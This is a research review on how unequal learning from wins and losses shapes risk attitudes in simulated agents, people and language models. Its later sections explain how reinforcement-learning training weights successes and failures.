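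Too much bias can make an agent keep choosing the worse option. Suppose one machine pays 40¢ with a 65 percent chance and another pays 40¢ with a 35 percent chance, for average payouts of 26¢ and 14¢. An agent learns three times as much from confirming outcomes as from disconfirming ones, and always picks the machine it values more. If it starts with the worse machine, its estimates settle at 24.7¢ for that machine and 15.3¢ for the better one, so it never switches, even though it sees both payouts. With a bias of 1.5, the estimates would move towards 17.9¢ for the worse machine and 22.1¢ for the better one, and the agent would switch once it valued the better machine more.

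Lefebvre and colleagues' equations imply that the threshold for an agent that always picks the higher estimate is the square root of the ratio between the two machines' odds, or about 1.9 here. The threshold is lower when the machines are more alike (about 1.2 at 60 and 50 percent), but choosing the worse machine then loses less reward. Estimates fluctuate, so an agent above the threshold can still escape by luck.

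When choices were noisy, confirmation bias still raised earnings if the reward probabilities drifted or switched between the two options one or three times. Without noise, no biased learner earned significantly more than the unbiased one. Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a bias of about 3, which another team estimated in people, would lower earnings in changing environments if people chose precisely.

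Their comparison gives every agent the same amount of noise. They acknowledge that an unbiased agent with less noise could do as well as a biased one with more, so the result shows that the bias can compensate for a flaw in how the agent chooses. In a similar case from Guo's *Why so gloomy?*, simulated players earned more by starting with expectations that were too low, when they also used the softmax rule and wrongly assumed that reward rates were changing. Such a bias can reduce reward once the flaw it offsets is fixed.

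### Evolving optimism or habit

Hoxha and colleagues let choice noise evolve along with the learning rates. Each simulated agent inherited five traits: α+, α−, the amount of noise in its choices, how strongly it tended to repeat its choices, and how quickly that habit built up. Agents chose between two options that won or lost one point, and saw only the result of the option they picked. After 160 trials, the researchers ranked the 1,000 agents by how often they had chosen the better option. The bottom 50 left no offspring, and the top 50 left two each. The researchers ran this for 200 generations and repeated it 100 times in each environment.

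| Environment | Runs that ended with α+ above α− | Average of α+ minus α− |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of 5% and 95% | 100% | +0.18 |
| Chances of 25% and 75% | 100% | +0.21 |
| Chances of 45% and 55% | 100% | +0.08 |
| Chances of 5% and 55% | 100% | +0.52 |
| Chances of 45% and 95% | 36% | −0.03 |
| Options swap once, at a fixed time | 100% | +0.22 |
| Options swap 7 times, at fixed times | 96% | +0.17 |
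| Options swap 31 times, at fixed times | 0% | −0.29 |

Optimism was strongest where rewards were rare and gave way to slight pessimism where they were common, as Cazé and van der Meer's argument predicts. But optimism also evolved in the first three environments, where the chances of reward lie evenly around 50 percent and equal learning rates produce the widest long-run gap. Hoxha and colleagues suggest that optimism makes agents less sensitive to chance outcomes. An agent that has found the 75 percent option will still lose a quarter of the time, and a low α− keeps it from switching after those losses. Optimism evolved even though selection could have made choices more precise instead, so it probably did more than compensate for a noisy choice rule.

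The habit of repeating choices evolved less consistently. It appeared in all runs with long learning periods of 80 trials and in 84 percent of runs with chances of 5 and 95 percent, but in none with chances of 45 and 55 percent. Repeating choices helps only after an agent has found the better option. When the better and worse options swapped places, agents always evolved the opposite tendency, to switch after repeating a choice for a while.

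Pessimistic agents do better when the options swap often, because a loss is then more likely to mean that a swap has happened. *Learning environment-specific learning rates* supports this with simulations in which agents with a low α− tended to earn more in a stable environment and agents with a high α− tended to earn more in a changing one. The value of α+ mattered less.

### When taking risks pays

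Both options in each of these tasks have the same prize, so none of the tasks offers a real choice about risk. The simulations in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* did offer one. Payoffs followed normal distributions, and one option's payoffs always varied more than the other's. The more variable option had the higher average payoff in some tasks, and the steadier option did in others. Agents played for 500 trials, saw only their own payoffs, and left more offspring if they earned more.

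When a population faced one task for 5,000 generations, its learning rates mostly evolved to suit that task. In tasks where the steady option gave 20 points more, α− rose to between 0.63 and 0.93 and ended above α+. In tasks where the variable option gave 20 points more, α− usually fell below 0.25, and α+ was higher than α− in 32 of 35 tasks. Selection acted more strongly on α− than on α+, probably because a low α− counters the hot stove effect.

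Other populations faced four tasks per lifetime with a single set of inherited learning rates. If the variable option was better in at least one of the four, α+ ended above α− on average. In the mixed environments, α− averaged between 0.13 and 0.32, and agents with rates in that range could learn to pick the better option in both kinds of task. A low α− does little harm when the steady option is better, since the agent still learns to prefer it, but a high α− can keep the agent from choosing the variable option when that one is better.

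Yet agents limited to one learning rate for both good and bad surprises performed almost as well in the mixed environments. Their single rate evolved to be low in most conditions, which weakens the hot stove effect. Selection for reward therefore favoured slow learning from bad surprises, which agents could achieve with or without asymmetry.

The researchers then gave the evolved agents choices between options with equal average payoffs. Although α+ was typically larger, the most common result for gains was that agents almost always avoided the more variable option. More agents chose the variable option when both options lost points on average. Depending on the mix of tasks they evolved in, 45 to 55 percent of these agents were more cautious about gains than about losses, compared with 44 to 53 percent of agents with a single learning rate.

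If this reversal appears almost as often when learning is equal, unequal learning can't be its main cause. A more likely cause is that the agents started with estimates of zero and learned only from the options they chose. Their risk attitudes also varied widely at the same asymmetry ratio, and the researchers conclude that the two separate learning rates would predict choices better than the difference between them. When an agent controls what it samples, a τ above 0.5 is not enough to predict that it will seek risk.

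### The cost when prizes differ

A bias that helps an agent rank machines with equal prizes can make it misrank machines with unequal ones. For example, the pessimistic agent that did well with chances of 80 and 90 percent values a 90 percent chance of 40¢ at 32.7¢ and a 25 percent chance of 200¢ at 28.6¢, although their average payouts are 36¢ and 50¢. At a temperature of 5, it picks the better machine only 30 percent of the time, while an even-handed agent does so 94 percent of the time.

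That mistake costs the pessimistic agent about 9¢ per choice, whereas its bias earned it only 0.3¢ per choice between the 80 and 90 percent machines. If one choice in thirty were the kind where it makes this mistake, the loss would cancel almost all of the benefit from the other twenty-nine.

Optimism has a similar cost. An agent with α+ twice α− values a 10 percent chance of 150¢ at 27.3¢, although its expected value is 15¢, so the agent usually gambles instead of taking a sure 20¢. At the same temperature, it earns about 2.7¢ less per choice than an even-handed agent.

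Inaccurate values also matter when an agent decides whether to play at all. The agent with a ratio of 6 is very good at telling the 10 and 20 percent machines apart, but it would pay a 10¢ fee to play either and lose money on both.

### What to expect from agents trained on many tasks

In an ordinary training run, the designer fixes the learning rule, and reward changes only the estimates or the policy. Reward can shape the asymmetry only if something also searches over learning rules. A designer might do this by tuning α+ and α−. Meta-reinforcement learning does it by training a network on many tasks until the network develops its own way of learning each one. Hoxha and colleagues cite a network that became optimistic when trained this way.

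If selection must produce one pair of learning rates for all tasks, the simulations suggest mild optimism when most tasks are stable and the agent sees only its own payoffs. Pessimism becomes more likely if rewards are common, conditions change often, or steady options usually yield more reward. But the tasks don't all count equally. When Hoxha and colleagues combined nine changing environments, optimism evolved even though the three that changed most often each favoured pessimism on their own. The researchers think the more stable environments had more influence on selection because agents scored higher in them.

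An agent that can tell tasks apart can adjust its learning rates to each one instead of using a compromise for all of them. Pulcu and Browning, in *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, separately varied how informative good and bad outcomes were, and people changed their learning rates in response. A trained network could likewise be optimistic in one setting and pessimistic in another. The ratio of its learning rates on one task would then be a poor predictor of its behaviour on the next.

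Training may also produce a learner that only looks biased. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, fitted a model with two learning rates to simulated agents that updated their beliefs by objective Bayesian inference. The fits showed optimism and confirmation bias. A Bayesian learner adjusts less as its evidence accumulates, which a model with two fixed rates can't represent. An agent trained to earn as much as possible across many stable tasks may well learn roughly this way, so a fitted α+ above α− would be weak evidence that it overvalues gambles.

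## How do language models respond to wins, losses and gambles?

A language model's weights stop changing after training, but it can still learn from its prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, if the prompt lists earlier plays of two slot machines and what each play paid, the model will tend to pick the machine that has paid more. Researchers can fit the learning rates α+ and α− to a model's choices just as they do for people. These rates describe how the model's answers depend on the listed outcomes, and they need not correspond to any estimate stored inside it.

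Other experiments leave out the learning. Researchers state the odds and prizes of a gamble in words and ask the model to choose. This measures risk attitude more directly, but it can't show whether the model learns unequally from good and bad surprises.

### Claude at the slot machines

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested how Claude v1.3, a 2023 model, learns from outcomes. It borrowed the design that Lefebvre and colleagues used with people in 2017. The prompt described four casinos, which Claude would visit 24 times each. Every casino had two slot machines, and every machine paid either $0.50 or nothing. The casinos matched the four pairs of symbols in the human experiment, and each machine had a 25 or 75 percent chance of paying out. Before each choice, the prompt listed all earlier plays and their payouts.

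The researchers ran the task 50 times. Claude's choices improved, as the average reward it gave up by not picking the better machine fell from $0.09 on the first visit to $0.05 on the last. A model with two learning rates fitted these choices much better than a model with one. The average α+ was 0.87 and the average α− was 0.10, an asymmetry ratio of 0.90. People in the original experiment showed a weaker asymmetry in the same direction.

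Taken literally, these rates imply a strong preference for gambles. Suppose a learner with these rates starts with an estimate of 20¢ for the 0¢/40¢ machine. One win raises the estimate to 37.4¢, and only after six 0¢ results in a row does it fall back below 20¢. In the long run the estimate averages 35.9¢, so the learner would usually turn down a sure 30¢ to play.

Claude did not face that choice in the experiment. Every machine paid the same prize. Optimistic and pessimistic learners rank such machines in the same order, so the experiment measured uneven updating but not risk attitude.

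In a second experiment, each choice of machine won or lost one point, and in half of the blocks the prompt also listed what the rejected machine would have given. Claude learned more from good surprises than bad ones for the machine it chose, and more from bad surprises than good ones for the machine it rejected. People show the same confirmation bias, and in both cases two learning rates were enough to describe it.

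A third experiment mixed Claude's own plays with plays that the prompt attributed to someone else. For its own plays, Claude had an α+ of 0.35 and an α− of 0.08. A single learning rate was enough to describe how it learned from the other player's. Because the comparison penalises extra parameters, it could have missed a small asymmetry there, but probably not a large one. Claude's α+ was also less than half its value in the first experiment, so rates measured in one experiment can't be assumed to hold in another.

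Schubert and colleagues then trained small transformer networks from scratch on slot machine tasks, with winning chances drawn evenly between 0 and 1. These networks had never seen human text, but fits to their choices showed all three patterns. The networks also earned more than either Claude or people. A language model could therefore acquire these patterns without copying them from human writing. The researchers suggest that uneven updating may be a rational way to play these tasks. But Godara's simulations showed that a learner that weighs all evidence correctly can also look optimistic when researchers fit two fixed learning rates to its choices, so the networks may not have been biased.

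### Is it optimism or habit?

A habit of repeating choices could explain all of Claude's results. In the first experiment, it would raise the fitted α+ and lower the fitted α−, as it does for people. In the second, a player who chooses the same machine out of habit would look like one who discounts evidence against it. In the third, the plays are someone else's, so Claude has no habit that could distort the fit. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could produce the fitted rates, but they did not include a habit in their models.

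More recent models often repeat their choices. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets that might hold gold. In one condition, both planets yielded gold 25 percent of the time, so neither was the better choice. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds at each of four randomness settings.

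At the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only 3 percent of their losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9 percent. In at least 90 percent of games, each model chose one planet at least 80 percent of the time. The favourite often depended on which planet was named first, because the models almost always tried that one first and an early win could keep them choosing it for the rest of the game. People who played a similar game split their choices about evenly on average.

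Wang and colleagues fitted one learning rate for all surprises and found low rates, between 0.09 and 0.22, and very consistent choices. They had capped the inverse temperature at 5, and nearly every fit reached the cap. Even at the cap, the fitted model repeats choices too rarely. If one planet's estimate is 0.25, its true average, and the other planet's is zero, an inverse temperature of 5 gives only a 78 percent chance of staying with the first, but DeepSeek and Gemini stayed 97 percent of the time even after a loss. The fit is missing something, possibly a more deterministic choice rule, a low α− or a habit. Wang and colleagues name perseveration as one of the terms to add next.

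Researchers who fitted two learning rates to these games would probably find α+ far above α−. This would not show that the models learn more from good news, even though it would seem to replicate the Claude result on newer models. No published test appears to separate habit from uneven updating in a language model.

Choices alone may not be enough to separate habit from learning. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated players who chose among four options based only on past rewards, with no habit, and fine-tuned a Llama model to predict their next choice. The model's prediction error was 0.392 when it saw the rewards and 0.475 when it saw only the earlier choices, compared with 1.386 for random guessing. Past choices partly reflect the rewards that led to them, so a sequence that looks like habit can come entirely from learning.

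### When only the last outcome counts

Other models react to losses immediately. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options for 100 rounds and showed them both payouts after every round. They gave the same tasks to 110 people. Unlike the casino task, two of these tasks offered a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble.

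| Gamble, against a sure 0 | Average payout | Models chose the gamble | People chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1 nine times in ten, otherwise lose 10 | −0.1 | 74–90% | 71% |
| Lose 1 nine times in ten, otherwise gain 10 | +0.1 | 14–49% | 28% |

The models mostly took the gamble that loses on average and avoided the one that gains on average. One fixed asymmetry ratio can't produce both preferences, because a learner values the losing gamble above zero only if its ratio is above 0.53, and any ratio above 0.47 makes it value the gaining gamble above zero too. Confirmation bias could produce both, because the learner usually sees the common outcome first and then sticks with the choice that outcome favors.

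Results from another task make confirmation bias unlikely. In each round, either one option paid 6 or the other paid 9, with equal chance. Suppose a learner with this bias values the first option at 0 and the second at 9, and has a learning rate of 0.10 for outcomes that contradict its choice. After a round in which the first option pays, its estimates are 0.6 and 8.1, so it still prefers the second. The models instead chose whichever option had paid in the previous round 87 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented the history. People did so 58 percent of the time.

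An agent that always picks whatever did better last time has a peculiar risk attitude. When it chooses between a sure 20¢ and a machine that is also worth 20¢ on average, its choice depends on how often the machine beats 20¢. It picks the machine 50 percent of the time if the machine pays 0¢ or 40¢ with equal odds, 10 percent of the time if the machine has a one-in-ten chance of paying 200¢ and otherwise pays nothing, and 90 percent of the time if the machine pays 24¢ nine times in ten and otherwise loses the agent 16¢. In a test that used only even gambles, this agent would look risk-neutral, and its disregard for rare losses would go undetected.

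The same preferences can arise when a model evaluates each payout relative to the others on offer. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on five slot machine tasks. The machines came in fixed pairs or triplets, and the prompt listed the payouts of every machine on offer. Afterwards, the models chose between machines that had not appeared together before.

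Hayes and colleagues describe the value of a payout as

v = (1 − ω) · absolute value + ω · relative value

where the relative value is 1 for the best payout in the round and 0 for the worst. If ω is 1 and there are two machines, a machine's learned value depends only on how often it beats its neighbour. Winning by 1¢ then counts as much as winning by 180¢, so a one-in-ten chance of 200¢ next to a sure 20¢ is worth 0.1 and the sure money is worth 0.9.

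The models used a mixture of absolute and relative values, and the wording of the prompt changed the mixture. They picked the machine with the higher relative value in 70 percent of the later choices when the prompt only listed the payouts, and in 83 percent when it also showed which machine had paid more in each round. These explicit comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75 to 82 percent, but lowered it from 77 to 73 percent in the later test, which added new pairings. In one task the models also sometimes preferred a machine that usually paid more than its neighbour but paid less on average.

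The learning rates for good and bad surprises, α+ and α−, are harder to measure when a model learns relative values. A payout of 20¢ may be a good surprise if the other option pays nothing and a bad one if it pays 40¢. Researchers who assume that the model learns from absolute amounts can therefore assign a surprise to the wrong learning rate. The same error can occur in studies of people if researchers assume the wrong starting value.

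Wang's models ignored losses, while Horowitz and Plonsky's switched options because of them. The two experiments differed in both their models and their feedback. A player who sees both payouts knows whether the other option would have been better, which a player who sees only a blank can't tell. Nobody seems to have run the same models with both kinds of feedback to see which difference matters. All the models in these learning experiments date from 2025 or earlier.

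### The same gamble as odds and as a history

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) presented the same gambles to 20 models in two ways. One version stated the odds, such as a 70 percent chance of $100. The other listed 20 or 100 past payouts from each option, without the odds. The models read these histories rather than choosing what to sample, so neither the hot stove effect nor a habit of repeating choices could affect the result. The researchers also tested 360 people.

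The models fell into two groups. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved much like an agent that always picks the higher average payout. The correlation between their choices and that agent's was between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was below 0.5. Reversing the order of the options or describing gains as losses also changed the conversational models' choices.

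Switching from odds to histories affected the leading reasoning models only moderately but the conversational models a lot. Smaller open models also changed a lot, even those with reasoning training. Part of any change is reasonable, because a short history can misrepresent the odds. If a gamble with a 70 percent chance of $100 pays 15 times out of 20, its average in the history is $75 instead of the expected $70. Consistent with this, many models came closer to the risk-neutral agent when given 100 payouts instead of 20.

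Ge and colleagues also fitted utility curves, in which an exponent of 1 means no curvature and a higher one means risk-seeking over gains. GPT-4.1's exponent was 0.79 with stated odds and 1.53 with histories. This is weak evidence of a switch from caution to risk-seeking, because the model's choices between gains were almost random in the same fit. With stated odds, the leading reasoning models had exponents of 0.81 to 0.87, although they chose almost exactly as a risk-neutral agent would. Three base pairs of gambles are too few to estimate a curve reliably. The direct comparison of choices is more trustworthy, and it suggests that the reasoning models were close to risk-neutral on these gambles.

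*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when it reasoned before answering. The model switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout became higher than the sure sum, and it showed little loss aversion. But prompting it to feel fear made it refuse nearly every gamble, and prompting it to feel anger made it accept gambles that were worse than the sure sum. Adding a fear signal to its internal activity instead made it cautious by degrees, and it still responded to the size of the prize.

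Even without an emotional prompt, the same model strongly preferred a known 50 percent chance to an unknown one. An agent that learns from outcomes rarely knows the odds, so a model that is neutral about gambles with stated odds may still avoid gambles it has only begun to try.

### Twelve cautious models

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026), Buchanan and Foster reached a different result. They asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, and every model was risk-averse. The degree of risk aversion varied between companies, so different companies' models chose different portfolios from the same menu.

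In one example, portfolio A has an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and portfolio B has 12 percent and 20 percent. A risk-neutral agent picks B. If an agent subtracts k times the variance from the expected return, A is worth 0.05 − 0.01k and B is worth 0.12 − 0.04k, so it picks A when k is above 2.3. A researcher can vary the returns and spreads to find the k at which a model switches portfolios. Buchanan and Foster estimated a single risk-aversion parameter for each model in a similar way. For open models, they read the score that the model gave to each answer, and for the others they inferred the scores from repeated choices.

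The models ranked portfolios consistently and almost never picked one that was worse on both counts. But how strongly a model favoured a portfolio could depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as its position in the menu or the addition of a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one already there.

Such shifts are easy to miss when a preference is strong. If a change in scores lowers the chance of picking A from 95 to 90 percent, the model still picks A almost every time. The same change would lower a 55 percent chance to 37 percent, so the model would usually pick B. A risk attitude measured with one menu is therefore least reliable for close decisions, where a small difference in attitude would matter most.

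These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Ge and colleagues. Buchanan and Foster made the models answer with a single token, which left no room to reason, and they compare such answers to fast, intuitive human judgement. The question was also about investment, and much written advice about investing is cautious. A model could be risk-averse in its first reaction and close to risk-neutral after working out the averages. Giving the same menus to the same models with and without reasoning would test this.

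### Is a model's boldness the same everywhere?

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone through wind and obstacles, deciding how urgently patients need care, and dividing money between investments. In each task, participants received information bit by bit, rated how dangerous the situation was, and then chose one of five actions, from very cautious to very bold. The researchers fitted a curve linking the danger rating to the action. If two models rate a situation as equally dangerous, the one that acts more boldly has the higher score for risk attitude.

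Most of the models were consistent within a task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated situations as similarly dangerous, it chose the same action in them more than 99 percent of the time on average, while Grok 4 did so 80 percent of the time. The models covered a narrower range of risk attitudes than the people did.

Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest across tasks, but Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was only 0.33 and not significant. The researchers report perfect agreement only after leaving Grok 4 out, and five models is a small sample. Nobody could know in advance whether an unfamiliar model would behave like the five or like Grok 4.

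This notion of risk attitude is also looser than one based on choices between a sure outcome and a gamble with the same average payoff. The score has no risk-neutral point, because it compares actions with danger ratings rather than average payoffs. It also depends on how each model uses the rating scale. If two models take the same action in the same situation, one that rates the danger as 8 out of 10 counts as bolder than one that rates it as 5. The ranking can therefore show that one model is more cautious than another by this measure, but not whether either is too cautious.

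### Loss aversion on request

Yechiam and Tarabeih (August 2026) showed in *Mimicry Without Understanding* how easily a prompt can change a model's attitude to losses. They offered GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B a series of coin flips that won $6 on tails and lost between $2 and $7 on heads. The prompt first described how people had supposedly responded to the same flips. In one version, most people turned down a flip that could lose $5. In the other, most accepted flips that could lose as much as they could win.

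The models responded like the people described in text they had processed. The table shows the weight of losses relative to gains, with 1 meaning equal weight. The prompt described the experiment as having either 10,583 or 43 participants.

| Model | People described as loss-averse | People described as gain-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, large experiment | 1.26 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o, small experiment | 1.22 | 1.07 |
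| Qwen2.5-72B, large experiment | 1.74 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, small experiment | 1.74 | 0.93 |

The change is large for Qwen. At a weight of 1.74, a $6 win makes up for a loss of at most $3.45, while at 0.94 it makes up for a loss of up to $6.38. The size of the experiment made almost no difference, although 43 people are much weaker evidence of how people in general behave than a larger sample would be.

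Scientific papers had the same effect. GPT-4o's weight was 1.09 with no abstract to read, 1.79 after the abstract of a meta-analysis that put people's average at 1.96, and 1.04 after an abstract that reported almost no loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the papers present loss aversion as a bias. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, and the models may just have been following it, so the coin-flip experiment is better evidence of copying.

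Another of their experiments suggests that the models copy people's choices without accounting for the reasons behind them. The prompt described two currencies of equal value and reported that people preferred 28 units of one to 26 of the other. Anyone would take the larger amount, so the choice is not evidence that people like that currency more. Both models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, still came to favour it, though less often when doing so cost them money. These are old models, and newer ones may copy less. If newer models do copy, a description of other people's choices in an agent's working documents could change its risk attitude without any wins or losses.

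### Does learning predict choices between described gambles?

The learning rule gives little reason to expect a link between how a model learns from gains and losses and how it chooses between described gambles. When a prompt states the odds, the model has no prediction errors to learn from, so α+ and α− play no part. Its choices can instead reflect curved utility, loss aversion or distorted probabilities, which may vary between models independently of how each one learns. A link could still exist if the same training produced both optimistic learning and a liking for described gambles, but the learning rule would not be its cause.

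No study appears to have fitted separate learning rates to a model and also measured how that model chooses between described gambles.

| Study | Fitted separate α+ and α− | Learned options that differ in risk | Gambles with stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Hayes and colleagues | Yes | In at least one task | No |
| Horowitz and Plonsky | No | Yes | No |
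| Wang and colleagues | No, one rate | No | No |
| Ge and colleagues | No | Yes, from ready-made histories | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | No, one rate | Yes | Yes |

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, came closest. They gave GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a version of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn about four decks of cards by drawing from them. The models also played the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which players can see the odds. A coin is hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and the player bets on the colour of that box.

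Two of the Iowa decks were equally good on average, but one had rare penalties and the other had smaller, more frequent ones. A model's preference between them may indicate how it learns. Suppose the first deck pays 50¢ nine times in ten and otherwise takes 200¢, while the second pays 50¢ or nothing with equal chance. Both average 25¢. A learner with an asymmetry ratio of 0.75 values the first at 41.1¢ and the second at 37.5¢, so it prefers the first. A learner with a ratio of 0.25 values them at −12.5¢ and 12.5¢, so it prefers the second.

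By the last ten rounds, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini leaned towards the deck with rare penalties, as an optimistic learner would, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards the deck with frequent ones. In the Cambridge task, which states the odds, the first three bet less than the other two, though they should have bet more if their optimism had carried over. Gemini usually staked under 30 percent of the maximum, GPT-4o under 50 percent and Claude a little over 60 percent, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90 percent whatever the odds. A risk-neutral player would always bet the maximum at even money, because the more common colour wins more often than it loses, so the high bets need not mean a love of risk.

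The models' fitted loss aversion also didn't match their fitted risk aversion. In the Iowa task, every model except GPT-4o was more loss-averse than the human players. In the Cambridge task, three of those four models were less risk-averse than people, and only Gemini was more risk-averse. Ranking the models by their card choices would have given the wrong order for their bets. Still, five models are too few to establish that the two kinds of behaviour are unrelated, and a model that gives the most weight to recent outcomes would also favour the deck with rare penalties.

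## How does training change the risk attitudes of language models?

Unlike prompting, training changes a model's parameters. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some of these algorithms weight successes more heavily than failures and others do the opposite, so they resemble asymmetric learners. However, they adjust the probability of an answer rather than an estimate of its value, and most of the scores they use are pass or fail. Both differences limit how unequal weighting can affect a model's risk attitude.

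### From a score to an update

At each step of policy-gradient training, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer receives a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each reward to get the answer's advantage. It then updates the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

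In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the baseline is the average reward of all the answers to the same prompt. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, and 2 of 8 answers are correct, the baseline is 0.25. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the positive advantages total +1.5 and the negative ones −1.5. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which rescales both signs equally. The advantage corresponds to the prediction error, and the baseline corresponds to the estimate.

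The simplest way for developers to upset this balance is to train only on successes. They can also weight successes and failures differently. W-REINFORCE, which *AGPO* (2026) describes, raises the probability of correct answers with a weight of λ and lowers that of wrong ones with a weight of 1, so a λ of 0.1 makes a wrong answer count ten times as much as a correct one.

A less obvious imbalance comes from clipping, which limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, write the clipped objective as the average of

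min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A)

where A is the advantage and ρ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Suppose ε_low is 0.2 and ε_high is 0.3. The algorithm stops pushing up a good answer that began at 10 percent once it reaches 13 percent, and stops pushing down a bad one once it reaches 8 percent. DAPO, a common recipe for training reasoning models, sets the two limits separately. Uneven limits are a milder asymmetry than separate weights, because they do nothing until the model has moved far enough to reach one of them.

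### A sure 0.5 against a gamble

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model repeatedly chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline of 0.5, is always zero for the sure option and either +0.5 or −0.5 for the gamble, so the model is updated only when it chooses the gamble.

Let p be the probability of choosing the gamble, and let θ be the score behind it, with p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). If η is the step size and w+ and w− are the weights on positive and negative advantages, a win raises θ by 0.5ηw+(1 − p) and a loss lowers it by 0.5ηw−(1 − p). The model gambles with probability p and wins half the time, so the average change in θ per choice is

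η(w+ − w−) · p(1 − p)/4

With equal weights this is zero. The model drifts towards the gamble if positive advantages weigh more, and away from it if negative ones do. With η at 0.1, w+ at 1 and w− at 0.5, a model that starts out gambling half the time will gamble 90 percent of the time after about 1,060 choices, provided random variation in the outcomes averages out. A value learner with the same imbalance would settle on an estimate of 0.67. The policy doesn't settle, so even slightly more weight on positive advantages eventually makes it gamble almost every time.

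The expectile reappears when the sure reward is larger. Suppose the model nearly always takes a sure reward of s, and the baseline tracks its average reward, so the baseline is close to s. The gamble's weighted wins then outweigh its weighted losses if w+(1 − s) is greater than w−s, which means

s < w+/(w+ + w−)

The right-hand side is the asymmetry ratio with weights in place of learning rates, and it is also the gamble's expectile. With the weights above, it is 0.67, so the model starts to move away from a sure 0.65 towards a gamble worth 0.5 on average. As the model gambles more, the baseline falls and the sure 0.65 begins to count as a success too, so the model settles at gambling a third of the time.

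If positive and negative advantages have equal weight, changing the baseline does not favour either the gamble or the sure reward. At a baseline of 0.2, a sure reward of 0.5 has an advantage of 0.3. A gamble with equal chances of 1 and 0 has an advantage of +0.8 or −0.2, which also averages 0.3. A low baseline gives nearly every outcome a positive advantage, but it raises the average advantage of both options equally.

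### Why pass-or-fail scores hide the bend

With separate weights for rewards above and below the baseline, the value of reward has a different slope on each side. This difference only shows up with at least three different rewards, because any two points lie on a straight line. If the only rewards are 0 and 1 and the baseline b is fixed, a pass counts for w+(1 − b) and a fail for −w−b, where w+ and w− are the weights above and below the baseline. These values are the original rewards scaled and shifted, so whatever the weights, the method with the best chance of passing still ranks first, and the average update for a given prompt points in the same direction.

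When a task gives partial credit, asymmetric learning can change a model's risk attitude. Suppose a coding task rewards the share of tests passed, and the model can choose between a cautious fix that always passes half the tests and a rewrite that passes all or none. Unequal weights on gains and penalties would then lead the model to favour one over the other, even if both earned the same average reward.

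A pass mark in the reward can also create a risk attitude, even if the learning algorithm weights gains and penalties equally. If a trading agent has 60¢ and passes only if it finishes with 100¢, it should prefer a one-in-ten chance of 40¢ to a sure 30¢, because the sure 30¢ would leave it with only 90¢.

With pass-or-fail scores, then, unequal weights have to act through something other than the ranking. Training uses only a few answers per prompt. If an algorithm raises the probability of the correct answers it sampled but never lowers the probability of the wrong ones, correct answers it didn't sample also become less likely. The weights also change how much the algorithm learns from easy prompts relative to hard ones. And many training systems learn from answers that an older version of the model wrote. The experiments are mainly about these effects, and they measure accuracy and variety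 rather than choices between sure rewards and gambles.

### Learning from an older model's answers

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies training on stale answers. It defines the advantage as r − V, where r is the reward and V is a baseline that the developer chooses. With rewards of 0 and 1, the model learns only from successes when V is 0 and only from failures when V is 1. When the model learns from fresh answers it generated itself, V changes the noise in training but not the average update, whereas with stale answers V can change what the model converges to.

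Suppose the older model solved a problem by one correct method 30 percent of the time, by another correct method 20 percent of the time, and otherwise got it wrong. Its average reward was 0.5. Arnal and colleagues' formula for the final policy, which assumes a separate score for every answer, gives these results:

| Baseline V | First correct method | Second correct method | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
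| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
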